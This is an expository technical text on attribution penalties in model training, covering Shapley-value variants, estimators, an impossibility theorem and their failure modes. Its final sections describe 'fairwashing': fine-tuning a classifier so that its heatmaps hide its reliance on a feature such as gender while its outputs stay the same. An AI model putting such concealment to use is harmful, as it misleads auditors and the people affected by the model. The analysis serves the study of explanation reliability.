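Researchers disagree about which version to use. Janzing and colleagues favor the marginal version because it corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use the conditional version and call it standard. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, finds none of the common choices more broadly applicable than the others. Using a single reference input avoids having to choose a distribution, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* warns that a neutral reference input may not exist.

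Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22". The marginal version runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example above. The conditional version needs a model of how the features depend on each other, and its results change with the list of features. Adding a third feature that always equals $x_1$ lowers the conditional value of $x_2$ from 1/4 to 1/6, even though the model being explained is the same.

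The conditional version has a more basic problem as a penalty. Suppose a trainer wants a model to ignore $x_2$, and the model is $f = x_1$, which already does. The conditional value of $x_2$ at (1, 1) is still half the difference between the output there and the average output. The penalty therefore depends only on the outputs for real data, so it is the same for $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ and can't push the model from one to the other. Training can lower it only by bringing the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) closer together, which makes the predictions worse. The marginal version does distinguish the two models, giving $x_2$ a value of 0 for $f = x_1$ and ½ for $f = x_2$. Conditional values are still useful for checking models that someone has altered on inputs outside the data, because they depend only on the outputs for real data.

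The trainer must also choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study models that add two independent features and an intercept, then convert the sum into a probability. When both features are at their averages, the Shapley values are zero for the sum but positive for the probability if the intercept is positive. For a probit model, which converts the sum using the normal distribution, with an intercept of 1 and feature standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formula gives the first feature a value of 0.135 for the probability. A penalty on these attributions would therefore be nonzero for this input only if they were computed for the probability.

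### Zero attribution with full reliance

The marginal and single-reference versions at least give zero to any feature that the model ignores. The reverse can fail, even in a model with two features. Let $f$ be XOR, the function behind the coin-flip example in the first section: the output is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and flipping either bit changes it to 1. With the reference (0, 0), the value function is $v(\emptyset) = f(0,0) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 0$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore

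$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1) = 0$$

and $x_2$ also gets 0. Each bit raises the output by 1 if it arrives first and lowers it by 1 if it arrives second, and the average is zero. At (1, 0) the same calculation gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0.

Random reference bits give a different result. At (1, 1), $v(\emptyset)$, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are all ½, because one random bit is enough to make the output random. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) calls this the balance property of XOR, meaning that averaging over any single input leaves a constant. Only the bit added second changes $v$, from ½ to 0, so each bit gets half of −½, or −¼.

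| Input | Output | $\phi_1, \phi_2$ with reference (0, 0) | $\phi_1, \phi_2$ with random reference bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | −¼, −¼ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | ¼, ¼ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | −¼, −¼ |

Suppose a trainer penalizes the squared Shapley value of $x_2$. With the reference (0, 0), the penalty is nonzero at only one of the four inputs, (0, 1). If the training data omit that input, the total penalty is zero. Yet $x_2$ still decides the output whenever $x_1 = 1$, and both inputs with $x_1 = 1$, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are in the data. With random reference bits, the penalty is 1/16 at every input, so it would discourage the model from using $x_2$ whatever the data.

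Random references don't solve the problem in general. The model $f = 3x_2 - 4x_1x_2$ outputs −1 at (1, 1), and setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output to 0. With random reference bits, $v(\emptyset) = ½$, $v(\{1\}) = -½$, $v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = -1$, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is ½(1 − ½) + ½(−1 + ½) = 0. For each choice of reference input, some models have a feature that affects the output at a given input but gets a Shapley value of 0. Which models these are depends on the choice of reference.

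A little algebra shows how large these sets are. Any function of two bits has the form

$$f = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_{12}\, x_1 x_2$$

With the reference (0, 0), the Shapley value of $x_2$ at (1, 1) is $b_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} b_{12}$, its own effect plus half of the joint effect. The model's output does not depend on $x_2$ only if $b_2$ and $b_{12}$ are both zero. But the attribution is zero for every model with $b_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2} b_{12}$, including XOR, where $b_2 = 1$ and $b_{12} = -2$.

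The point where training reaches this line depends on the starting coefficients. Suppose a model starts with $b_2 = 1$ and $b_{12} = 0$, and gradient descent minimizes the squared attribution at (1, 1) without any task loss. The gradient is twice as large for $b_2$ as for $b_{12}$, so the model reaches the line at $b_2 = 0.2$ and $b_{12} = -0.4$. Flipping $x_2$ now changes the output by 0.2 instead of 1, so the penalty has removed most of the model's reliance on $x_2$ but not all of it, even though the attribution is zero. Also penalizing the attribution at (0, 1) would fix this, because the attribution there is $b_2$ alone, and both penalties are zero only if $b_2$ and $b_{12}$ are both zero.

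Attributions can also rank features in the wrong order for a given input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model whose output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$ and −½ if $x_2 = 0$. At (1, 1), changing $x_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, while changing $x_1$ alone moves it to 3/2. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value at (1, 1) is 0 for $x_1$ and ¼ for $x_2$.

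The score for $x_2$ is partly justified, since the model uses $x_2$ when $x_1 = 0$. The score for $x_1$ is a more serious problem for a penalty, which would treat $x_1$ as unused at exactly the input where only $x_1$ matters. Létoffé and colleagues respond by keeping Shapley values but changing the value function to one based on which sets of features, once fixed, guarantee the prediction.

None of this happens in linear models. Kumar and colleagues show that with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, where $w_i$ is its weight. This value is zero only if the weight is zero or the feature equals its mean. A penalty on the squared value, summed over the data, is a positive constant times $w_i^2$, as with gradient-based penalties in linear models.

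### Where the credit goes

The efficiency axiom guarantees that the Shapley values at an input add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$. Here $v(\emptyset)$ is the output at the reference input in the single-reference version, and the average output over the training data in the marginal version. If training leaves $f(x)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ unchanged, the sum can't change, so when a penalty lowers the token's attribution by 0.3, the attributions of the other features must rise by 0.3 in total.

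Plain gradients have no such constraint, so a network can lower all of them at once by flattening its output around each training image. Efficiency blocks this way of satisfying a penalty, but it also means that when penalized training darkens the heatmap on the token, the heatmap must brighten elsewhere, perhaps on the lungs. That brightening is not separate evidence that the network has learned to use the lungs. The credit could also have gone to some other trace of the hospital.

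The credit can even move to the right feature while the model still relies on the wrong one. Suppose that in the earlier data, where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the correct output is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). The table compares three models that are perfectly accurate on these data, with (0, 0) as the reference.

| Model | $\phi_1$ at (1, 1) | $\phi_2$ at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 1) after setting $x_2$ to 0 |
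|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $2x_1x_2 - x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the attribution to $x_2$ rules out the model $x_2$, but it is zero for both $x_1$ and $2x_1x_2 - x_2$, which have identical attributions. The model $x_1$ ignores $x_2$, while the output of $2x_1x_2 - x_2$ falls from 1 to 0 if $x_2$ changes from 1 to 0 and $x_1$ stays at 1. The second model's attribution to $x_2$ is still zero because the Shapley value averages two opposite effects: $x_2$ lowers the output by 1 when it is added before $x_1$ and raises it by 1 when it is added after. The output is lowered only at the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, so the task loss doesn't penalize it.

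Equal sharing can also make an attribution small just because many features take part. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature's Shapley value is then $f(x)/d$, regardless of the feature's own size, because $v$ is zero unless all $d$ features are present. With 100 features, one of which is the token, the token's attribution is 1% of the output, yet setting the token to its average of zero would make the output zero. A trainer who stops when the token's share is below some threshold, such as 5%, would accept this model without any training against the token.

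### An impossibility theorem

The examples so far are specific functions, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the counterpart of the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used Shapley method, have both properties.

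Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who has the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output changes as feature $j$ varies within some range around its present value. One of their examples is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The reference inputs include values of feature $j$ outside the range in question. An all-black reference image usually satisfies this.
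- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this when the behavior within the range is piecewise linear too.

Under these assumptions, for any behavior within the range and any number, there is a model with that behavior whose attribution for feature $j$ equals that number.

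An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 1, the reference 0 and the range 0.8 to 1.2. By completeness, the attribution is $f(1) - f(0)$, which does not determine the slope around 1. A model that is zero everywhere has an attribution of 0. So does a model whose output falls from 0 to −1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8, then climbs steeply to 1 as the input goes from 0.8 to 1.2, passing through 0 at the input 1. A model that rises from 0 to 1 before the input reaches 0.8 and is flat from there on has an attribution of 1, although small changes to the input have no effect. With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on feature $j$ alone. By linearity, the other features then get zero attribution, so feature $j$ gets the whole difference.

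It follows that nobody can tell two behaviors apart from the attributions alone. Bilodeau and colleagues consider tests that use the attributions to classify a model as sensitive or insensitive to the feature. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a sensitive model, and its specificity is the probability that it clears an insensitive one, each measured on the model of that kind for which the test performs worst. For any test based on a complete and linear method, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin also gives a sum of 1 (½ + ½), as does flagging every model (1 + 0). In this sense, the test is "no better than guessing". The result describes the worst case and doesn't imply that attributions are wrong half the time for ordinary models.

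The theorem doesn't apply to the simple gradient because the gradient doesn't use a reference input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes to a feature, a test based on the gradient can be right every time, while tests based on SHAP or integrated gradients still can't do better than guessing. The gradient loses this advantage for larger changes, such as replacing a hospital's token.

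### Models that training produces

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. In a simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method performed close to chance on the images.

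These experiments leave some room for attributions in training. They tested small changes to single pixels, and a method can fail at that and still detect that a network relies on a whole token. The theorem doesn't cover the full replacement of a feature by its reference value either, since the reference must lie outside the range in question. (XOR shows that Shapley values can fail in that case too.)

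A stronger reply is that the theorem concerns which functions exist in a rich class of models, while a trainer cares about which ones training produces. Training doesn't usually produce a function that falls in one region just to offset a rise in another. But this reply is weaker for penalized networks, because the penalty favors such offsets, which lower the score. Even in Bilodeau and colleagues' networks, which weren't trained to hide their sensitivity, the attributions revealed little of it. The two-bit calculation above suggests an intermediate outcome, in which the penalty reduces reliance substantially but less than the attribution indicates.

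If the attributions are too weak as evidence, the trainer can test directly whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature. Their simplest test draws random values within the range and flags the model if the output changes. It never flags an insensitive model, and the probability that it detects a sensitive one approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%, if changes of up to 5% in the pixels move the output by at least 1% and the model's output never changes faster than its input. By the same formula, a single pixel needs five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels because the trainer assumes nothing about which combinations of values matter. A trainer who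 knows what the tokens look like can test far fewer combinations, as in the marker swaps on COVID-19 radiographs.

The theorem also concerns conclusions drawn from the attributions at one input, whereas a penalty acts on many. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that a function can depend on a feature even if the feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every input in the data. In their example, the data lie on a ring in the plane, and one feature's Shapley value is zero everywhere on the ring although the output clearly varies with that feature. They chose the function's outputs off the ring to make these values zero, since the marginal version evaluates the function there even though no data lie there.

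They then proved a positive result about the set of all combinations of the values that individual features take in the data, including combinations that never occur together. If a feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every input in this set, the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in the set, which includes the real data. A penalty needs this result, which is the converse of the dummy axiom. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend it by showing that if the values are small on average instead of exactly zero, removing the feature has little effect.

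The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns a single input and the result concerns a whole grid of them. It is also easy to apply to a table of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column separately to produce random combinations of values, then compute the Shapley values on the shuffled rows. Someone training a model could compute a penalty on such rows too. If the table held patient records with ten columns, many of the shuffled rows would still resemble patients. With radiographs, each pixel would come from a different image, so the penalty would constrain the network mainly on noise.

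## When Shapley values are only estimated

All the results above concern exact Shapley values, which are rarely practical to compute during training. The formula uses the value function for every subset of the features, and 20 features have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 subsets. Training runs therefore use estimates. The second premise, that the number computed in training is close to the attribution as defined, depends on how accurate those estimates are.

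Grouping features sometimes makes it practical to compute Shapley values exactly. A trainer who cares only about the token can treat its pixels as one feature and the rest of the radiograph as another. Two features have four subsets, so computing the exact value takes four runs of the network per reference input. This works for a penalty on one mask, but not for penalties that compare many attributions, such as those that favor smooth heatmaps.

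### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so the obvious estimate is an average over a few random ones. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure. With a single reference input, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the reference input and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in that order.
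3. Record the change in the output after each switch as that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's contributions.

With 20 features, one order takes 21 runs of the model. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its standard deviation takes four times as many orders. An estimate from only a few orders can be far off. For example, for the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with an all-zero reference, the true Shapley values are ⅓ each. The output changes only when the last feature is added, so each order gives 1 to that feature and 0 to the other two.

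Using each order with its reverse reduces the error. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that a single such pair gives the exact values if features interact at most two at a time. Of any two interacting features, each arrives second in one of the two orders, so they share their joint effect equally. With 20 features, this takes 40 runs instead of a million. But deep networks can have interactions among many features, and for these a pair of orders gives only an estimate. In the three-feature product, it gives ½, 0 and ½.

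### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, another common estimator, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores that predict the value function by simple addition:

$$v(S) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

The scores must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, as the efficiency axiom requires. Among all scores that do, the method picks those with the smallest squared error over the other subsets, where each subset has the weight

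$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With four features, a subset of one or three features has a weight of ¼ and a subset of two has ⅛. If the regression includes every subset, these weights make the solution equal to the Shapley values. The saving comes from using only some of them. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the steps:

1. Compute $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$, which fix the total.
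2. Draw random subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. Compute $v$ for each one.
4. Solve the regression on these subsets alone, keeping the total fixed.

Because the scores sum to a fixed total, there are only $n - 1$ independent unknowns. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the regression has a unique solution only if the sampled subsets supply $n - 1$ independent equations. With three features, the subsets {1} and {2, 3} don't supply enough. The first gives an equation for $\phi_1$, and the second gives one for $\phi_2 + \phi_3$, which is already fixed as the total minus $\phi_1$, so nothing determines how the second and third features divide their share. Any number of random draws can fail in this way, although the chance becomes tiny as the number grows, so Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that KernelSHAP can't be called unbiased.

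KernelSHAP's bias hardly matters in practice. Covert and Lee ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data, and nearly all the error came from variance. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but on the census data it needed about 30 times as many samples for the same accuracy. Drawing each subset together with its complement cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average over four datasets.

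### Which axioms survive

Rozemberczki and colleagues complain that most work justifies Shapley values by their axioms and then uses approximations for which the axioms don't hold. They call this "the greatest unresolved issue" in applying Shapley values to machine learning. How serious the issue is depends on the axiom and the estimator. The table assumes a fixed value function.

| Axiom | Sampled orders | KernelSHAP |
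|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Exact | Exact |
| Dummy | Exact | Approximate |
| Additivity | Exact with the same orders throughout | Exact with the same subsets throughout |
| Symmetry | Approximate | Approximate |

With sampled orders, a feature that the model ignores contributes zero in every order, so its estimate is zero. KernelSHAP can give such a feature a large attribution. For example, consider the model $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1, 1), with an all-zero reference and a third feature that the model ignores. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only the subsets {1} and {2}. The output is 0 for both, so the regression sets $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ to 0. Because the attributions must sum to the output of 1, $\phi_3$ is then 1. A penalty on the attribution to $x_3$ would therefore increase this model's loss even though the model ignores $x_3$.

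Adding the complements {2, 3} and {1, 3} gives the correct values of ½, ½ and 0, but complements aren't always enough. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with an ignored fourth feature, the subsets {1}, {2} and {3} and their complements give ½ to each of the first three features and −½ to the ignored one. Errors like these shrink as the sample grows, but sometimes slowly. In a five-feature example from Mayer and Wüthrich, one feature interacts with only one other and has an exact value of −0.815. Using 100 random draws with complements gave it −0.859, while one pair of feature orders gave the exact value.

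Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, propose a weaker standard that estimates can meet. Each feature has an error allowance of $\varepsilon_1|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2$, one part relative to its true value and one part absolute. Estimates meet the standard if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, three conditions hold together:

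- If a feature's true value is zero, its estimate is within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero.
- If two features have equal true values, their estimates differ by at most the sum of their allowances.
- If one feature adds at least as much as another to every subset, and more to some, its estimate is not lower than the other's by more than the sum of their allowances.

Exact Shapley values satisfy this with $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\delta$ all zero. Zhou and colleagues leave out the efficiency and additivity axioms. The first condition matters most for a penalty because it limits how much the method can penalize a feature whose true Shapley value is already zero.

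Guaranteeing the standard takes a lot of computation. With 20 features, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Zhou and colleagues' bound for estimates that share the same samples requires a standard deviation of at most 0.0005 for a feature whose true value is zero. If that feature's contributions cancel out on average but vary between orders with a standard deviation of 0.3, meeting this requirement takes 360,000 orders, which is more work than computing the exact values. Far fewer orders may be enough because the bound isn't tight, but the bound can't be used to work out how many.

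### Why two estimates disagree

Two estimates of the same attribution can differ because of random sampling, different reference samples, or different estimators. Drawing more orders or subsets removes only the first kind of difference.

The estimate depends on the reference sample. Suppose a linear model gives the token's brightness a weight of 1, and the brightness is 0.6. Its marginal Shapley value is 0.6 minus the average brightness in the reference sample, so an average of 0.5 gives 0.1 and an average of 0.4 gives 0.2. Sampling more feature orders won't reduce this difference. Larger reference samples will if both are drawn from the same data, but the trainer still has to decide whether those data should come from one hospital or all of them.

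Different estimators may also estimate different quantities. Mayer and Wüthrich note that TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, usually gives different values from sampled orders and KernelSHAP because it uses a conditional value function and they typically use a marginal one. Other methods have an error that doesn't depend on sampling subsets. Deep SHAP, for example, approximates Shapley values with a modified backward pass through the network. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) compared it with exact values on two kinds of network trained on a dataset with eight features. Deep SHAP's average error was 0.31 for one kind and 0.52 for the other, while KernelSHAP at its default setting matched the exact values.

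These differences matter when someone checks a penalized model with an attribution method that wasn't used in training. If the two methods disagree about the token, the model may have learned to satisfy only the one used in training, but the methods may also have disagreed before the penalty was added. Running both on a model trained without the penalty, with the same reference sample, would help distinguish these cases.

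### Noise in a squared penalty

With Shapley estimates, as with single-draw expected gradients, a squared penalty is too large on average even if the estimates themselves are correct on average. Let $a$ be the true attribution and $\hat{a} = a + e$ its estimate, where the error $e$ has a mean of zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{a}^2] = a^2 + 2a\,\mathbb{E}[e] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] = a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{a})$$

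If the true attribution is 0.1 and the estimate's standard deviation is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Nine tenths of that is variance, so reducing the variance lowers the penalty more than reducing the attribution does. One way to reduce the variance is to flatten the model, because halving all its outputs divides both terms by four. The same variance term appears when the target isn't zero, because $\mathbb{E}[(\hat{a} - t)^2] = (a - t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{a})$.

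Averaging several estimates before squaring reduces the bias. Nine independent draws divide the variance by nine, so the average penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.02, half of which is variance. It takes 90 draws to reduce the variance to a tenth of the true squared value.

Multiplying two independent estimates removes the bias entirely, since their errors are unrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{a}_1 \hat{a}_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{a}_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{a}_2] = a^2$$

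This takes only twice as much computation as one estimate, but the product is noisy. In the example, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, and it is often negative. Training relies on these errors averaging out over many steps. The method also works only for squared penalties. A penalty on the absolute value has a similar bias, which multiplying estimates doesn't correct. In the example, that penalty averages about 0.25 instead of 0.1 if the errors are normally distributed.

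The bias can help. Suppose the trainer wants the model to ignore $x_2$ and estimates its Shapley value from one random order with a single reference input. The average penalty is the average of the feature's squared contributions, which is zero only if switching $x_2$ never changes the output, whichever features are already in place. This is stricter than requiring a Shapley value of zero. In the earlier model $2x_1x_2 - x_2$, the two contributions of $x_2$ at (1, 1), −1 and 1, cancel in the exact Shapley value, but the single-order penalty is 1 every time. Averaging many orders, or multiplying two independent estimates, would let the contributions cancel again and hide the model's reliance on $x_2$.

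With KernelSHAP the variance is less useful, because a feature's estimate also includes errors from the effects of other features. In the example with $x_1x_2$ and an ignored third feature, the optimizer can lower the penalty on $x_3$ by weakening the model's use of $x_1$ and $x_2$, even though the trainer wants to keep that use. Variance is also harmful when the penalty covers features that the model should use, because contributions that vary between orders often reflect a real interaction, which the penalty discourages.

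### Networks with exact attributions

A trainer can also avoid estimation by choosing a network whose exact attributions take little compute. Wang and colleagues build networks from small modules that each take only a few features, usually two to four. Two features have only four subsets, so a module with two features can compute its Shapley values directly from the formula. In the shallow version, the network adds up the outputs of many modules. By the additivity axiom, each feature's Shapley value for the whole network is the sum of its values in the modules, so the forward pass that makes the prediction also produces exact attributions. However, features can interact only if they share a module.

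The deep version allows wider interactions by feeding the attributions from one layer into the next. Its final scores still add up to the output, and a feature at its reference value still gets zero, but the scores are no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values. On the dataset with eight features, the scores differed from the exact Shapley values by 0.05 on average, and KernelSHAP was more accurate.

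These networks need about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, the deep version reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a similar convolutional network, but the best models of the time exceeded 99%. Wang and colleagues also trained with penalties on the attributions. On a breast cancer dataset, a penalty favoring sparse attributions raised their measured sparsity from 0.21 to 0.84 while accuracy stayed at 96%. Sparser attributions don't establish that the network relied on fewer features.

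Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, make integrated gradients exact in one pass by removing the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. In a ReLU network without them, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number:

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average along that line equals the gradient at the input. With a zero reference, this makes integrated gradients equal to gradient times input.

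These networks have no bias terms, so they can't produce $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the function whose flat region made gradient times input fail in the earlier example.

In ordinary networks the shortcut is a poor approximation. Hesse and colleagues compared the two attributions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found an average relative difference of 94% for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Removing the bias terms reduced the difference to 0.0%, but it also lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) from 92.6% to 91.1%.

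They then repeated Erion and colleagues' experiment on medical records, in which the penalty favors a few large attributions. Their method predicted survival better than the other methods that need only one gradient per example. Expected gradients improved with more draws, needing about 32 to match their method and doing slightly better with more. With 32 draws, training ResNet-50 on ImageNet would take about 130 times as long as with the one-pass method. Better approximations gave better predictions, which supports the importance of the second premise. But the penalty wasn't a square, so the experiment doesn't measure the variance bias derived above.

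The one-pass method always uses zero as the reference input, and Hesse and colleagues warn that features close to zero generally get low scores. In Decoy MNIST, if zero means black, the square beside the digit 9 has a brightness of 30 and the square beside the digit 0 has a brightness of 255. For the same gradient, the squared penalty on the darker square is about 70 times smaller.

The first premise also still fails under exact computation, because these networks can represent the earlier counterexamples. The model $2x_1x_2 - x_2$ fits in a single two-feature module. A network without bias terms can compute the smaller of two positive numbers as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and exact integrated gradients still miss the network's reliance on the larger one.

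## How attributions can change while outputs stay the same

The third premise is that training can't lower an attribution without changing the model's outputs on real data. If this is false, computing attributions exactly doesn't help. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that it is false for several common attribution methods. For any classifier and almost any pattern of attributions, there is another classifier that has those attributions and gives the same output as the original for every real input.

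### Slopes that the data don't determine

The theorem assumes that real data fill only a small part of the input space. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 brightness values, and most combinations of them look like static. Real images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions of the manifold and $D$ the number of features. For any classifier $g$ and any target attribution $t$, there is a second classifier $\tilde g$ that equals $g$ everywhere on the manifold and whose attributions $\tilde h$ satisfy

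$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde h_i(x) - t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point $x$ on the manifold. This holds for the gradient, gradient times input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), after scaling so that all attributions and targets lie between −½ and ½.

A model with two features shows the idea of the proof. Suppose $x_2$ is 0 in all real data, so the manifold is the horizontal axis, and let $f(x_1)$ be the model's output there. Now define

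$$F(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) + v\,x_2$$

For any number $v$, $F$ equals $f$ on real data, but the gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_2$ is $v$. The data determine only the slope along the manifold, not the slope across it. For a curved manifold, Anders and colleagues choose local coordinates in which it is flat, then join the pieces smoothly. The data determine $d$ of the $D$ slopes at a point, and the other $D - d$ can match the target exactly. Each of the $d$ determined slopes differs from its target by at most 1, which gives the bound.

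Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to approximate images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. The bound is then 30/784 = 0.038, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2 per pixel.

Because the bound is an average over all the pixels, it doesn't determine what happens to a small mask. If a hospital token covers 8 of the 784 pixels, those 8 could carry some of the remaining error. If real radiographs also vary in the brightness of the token while everything else stays the same, that direction lies along the manifold, so the outputs on real data determine the slope. The theorem therefore shows that a heatmap as a whole is easy to change, but not that training can bring the gradient on every mask to zero without changing the outputs on real data.

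### The loan example

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled to lie between 0 and 1). The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so gender decides almost everything. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so adding 1,000 times this quantity leaves the score unchanged:

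$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 0.1\,\text{income} + 1000\,(0.4\,\text{income} - \text{taxes}) = 0.9\,\text{gender} + 400.1\,\text{income} - 1000\,\text{taxes}$$

A man with an income of 0.5 pays taxes of 0.2. His original score is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and his new one is 0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = 0.95. But gender's share of the total absolute weight has fallen from 90% to 0.06%, so gender would look negligible on a bar chart of the attributions.

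The weight on gender is still 0.9 and only looks small next to the others. A penalty on the square of gender's own attribution would be $0.81\lambda$ for both models. But the change would lower a penalty on gender's share of the total, and it would mislead a person who compares the bars.

A nonlinear model can defeat the penalty on gender's own attribution too. Gender takes only two values here, so the data don't determine the slope at either of them. Write $x_g$ for gender and replace the term $0.9\,x_g$ with

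$$0.9 \cdot \frac{3x_g - x_g^3}{2}$$

This is still 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, so every real score stays the same. Its derivative is $0.9\,(3 - 3x_g^2)/2$, which is zero at 1 and −1. A penalty on the gradient would therefore be zero for every applicant, although changing an applicant's gender would still move the score by 1.8. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero would still give gender 0.9 or −0.9, because it measures the whole change from the reference input.

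### The same loss with a different aim

Nobody can rewrite a deep network by hand in this way, so Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks to approximate the altered classifier. They minimized

$$\sum_k \big\|g(x^{(k)}) - \tilde g(x^{(k)})\big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_k \big\|\tilde h(x^{(k)}) - t\big\|^2$$

The second sum is an attribution penalty, with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$. The first sum replaces the task loss and pushes the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs instead of the labels. If the old network is nearly always right, its outputs are almost the same as the labels. A trainer who wants a network to stop using a token would therefore run nearly the same optimization as a vendor who wants to hide that the network uses it. The trainer and vendor differ in their aims, which don't appear in the loss, and in whether they match the labels or the old network's outputs.

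Anders and colleagues chose a target heatmap shaped like the number 42. On test images, the similarity between the new heatmaps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy went from 94.7% to between 94.5% and 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the attribution method, and from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1% on CIFAR-10. The outputs therefore stayed nearly the same, whereas the theorem keeps them exactly the same. In a single altered network, the heatmaps from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all showed the 42. These methods are so similar that agreement between them is weak evidence that a heatmap is right.

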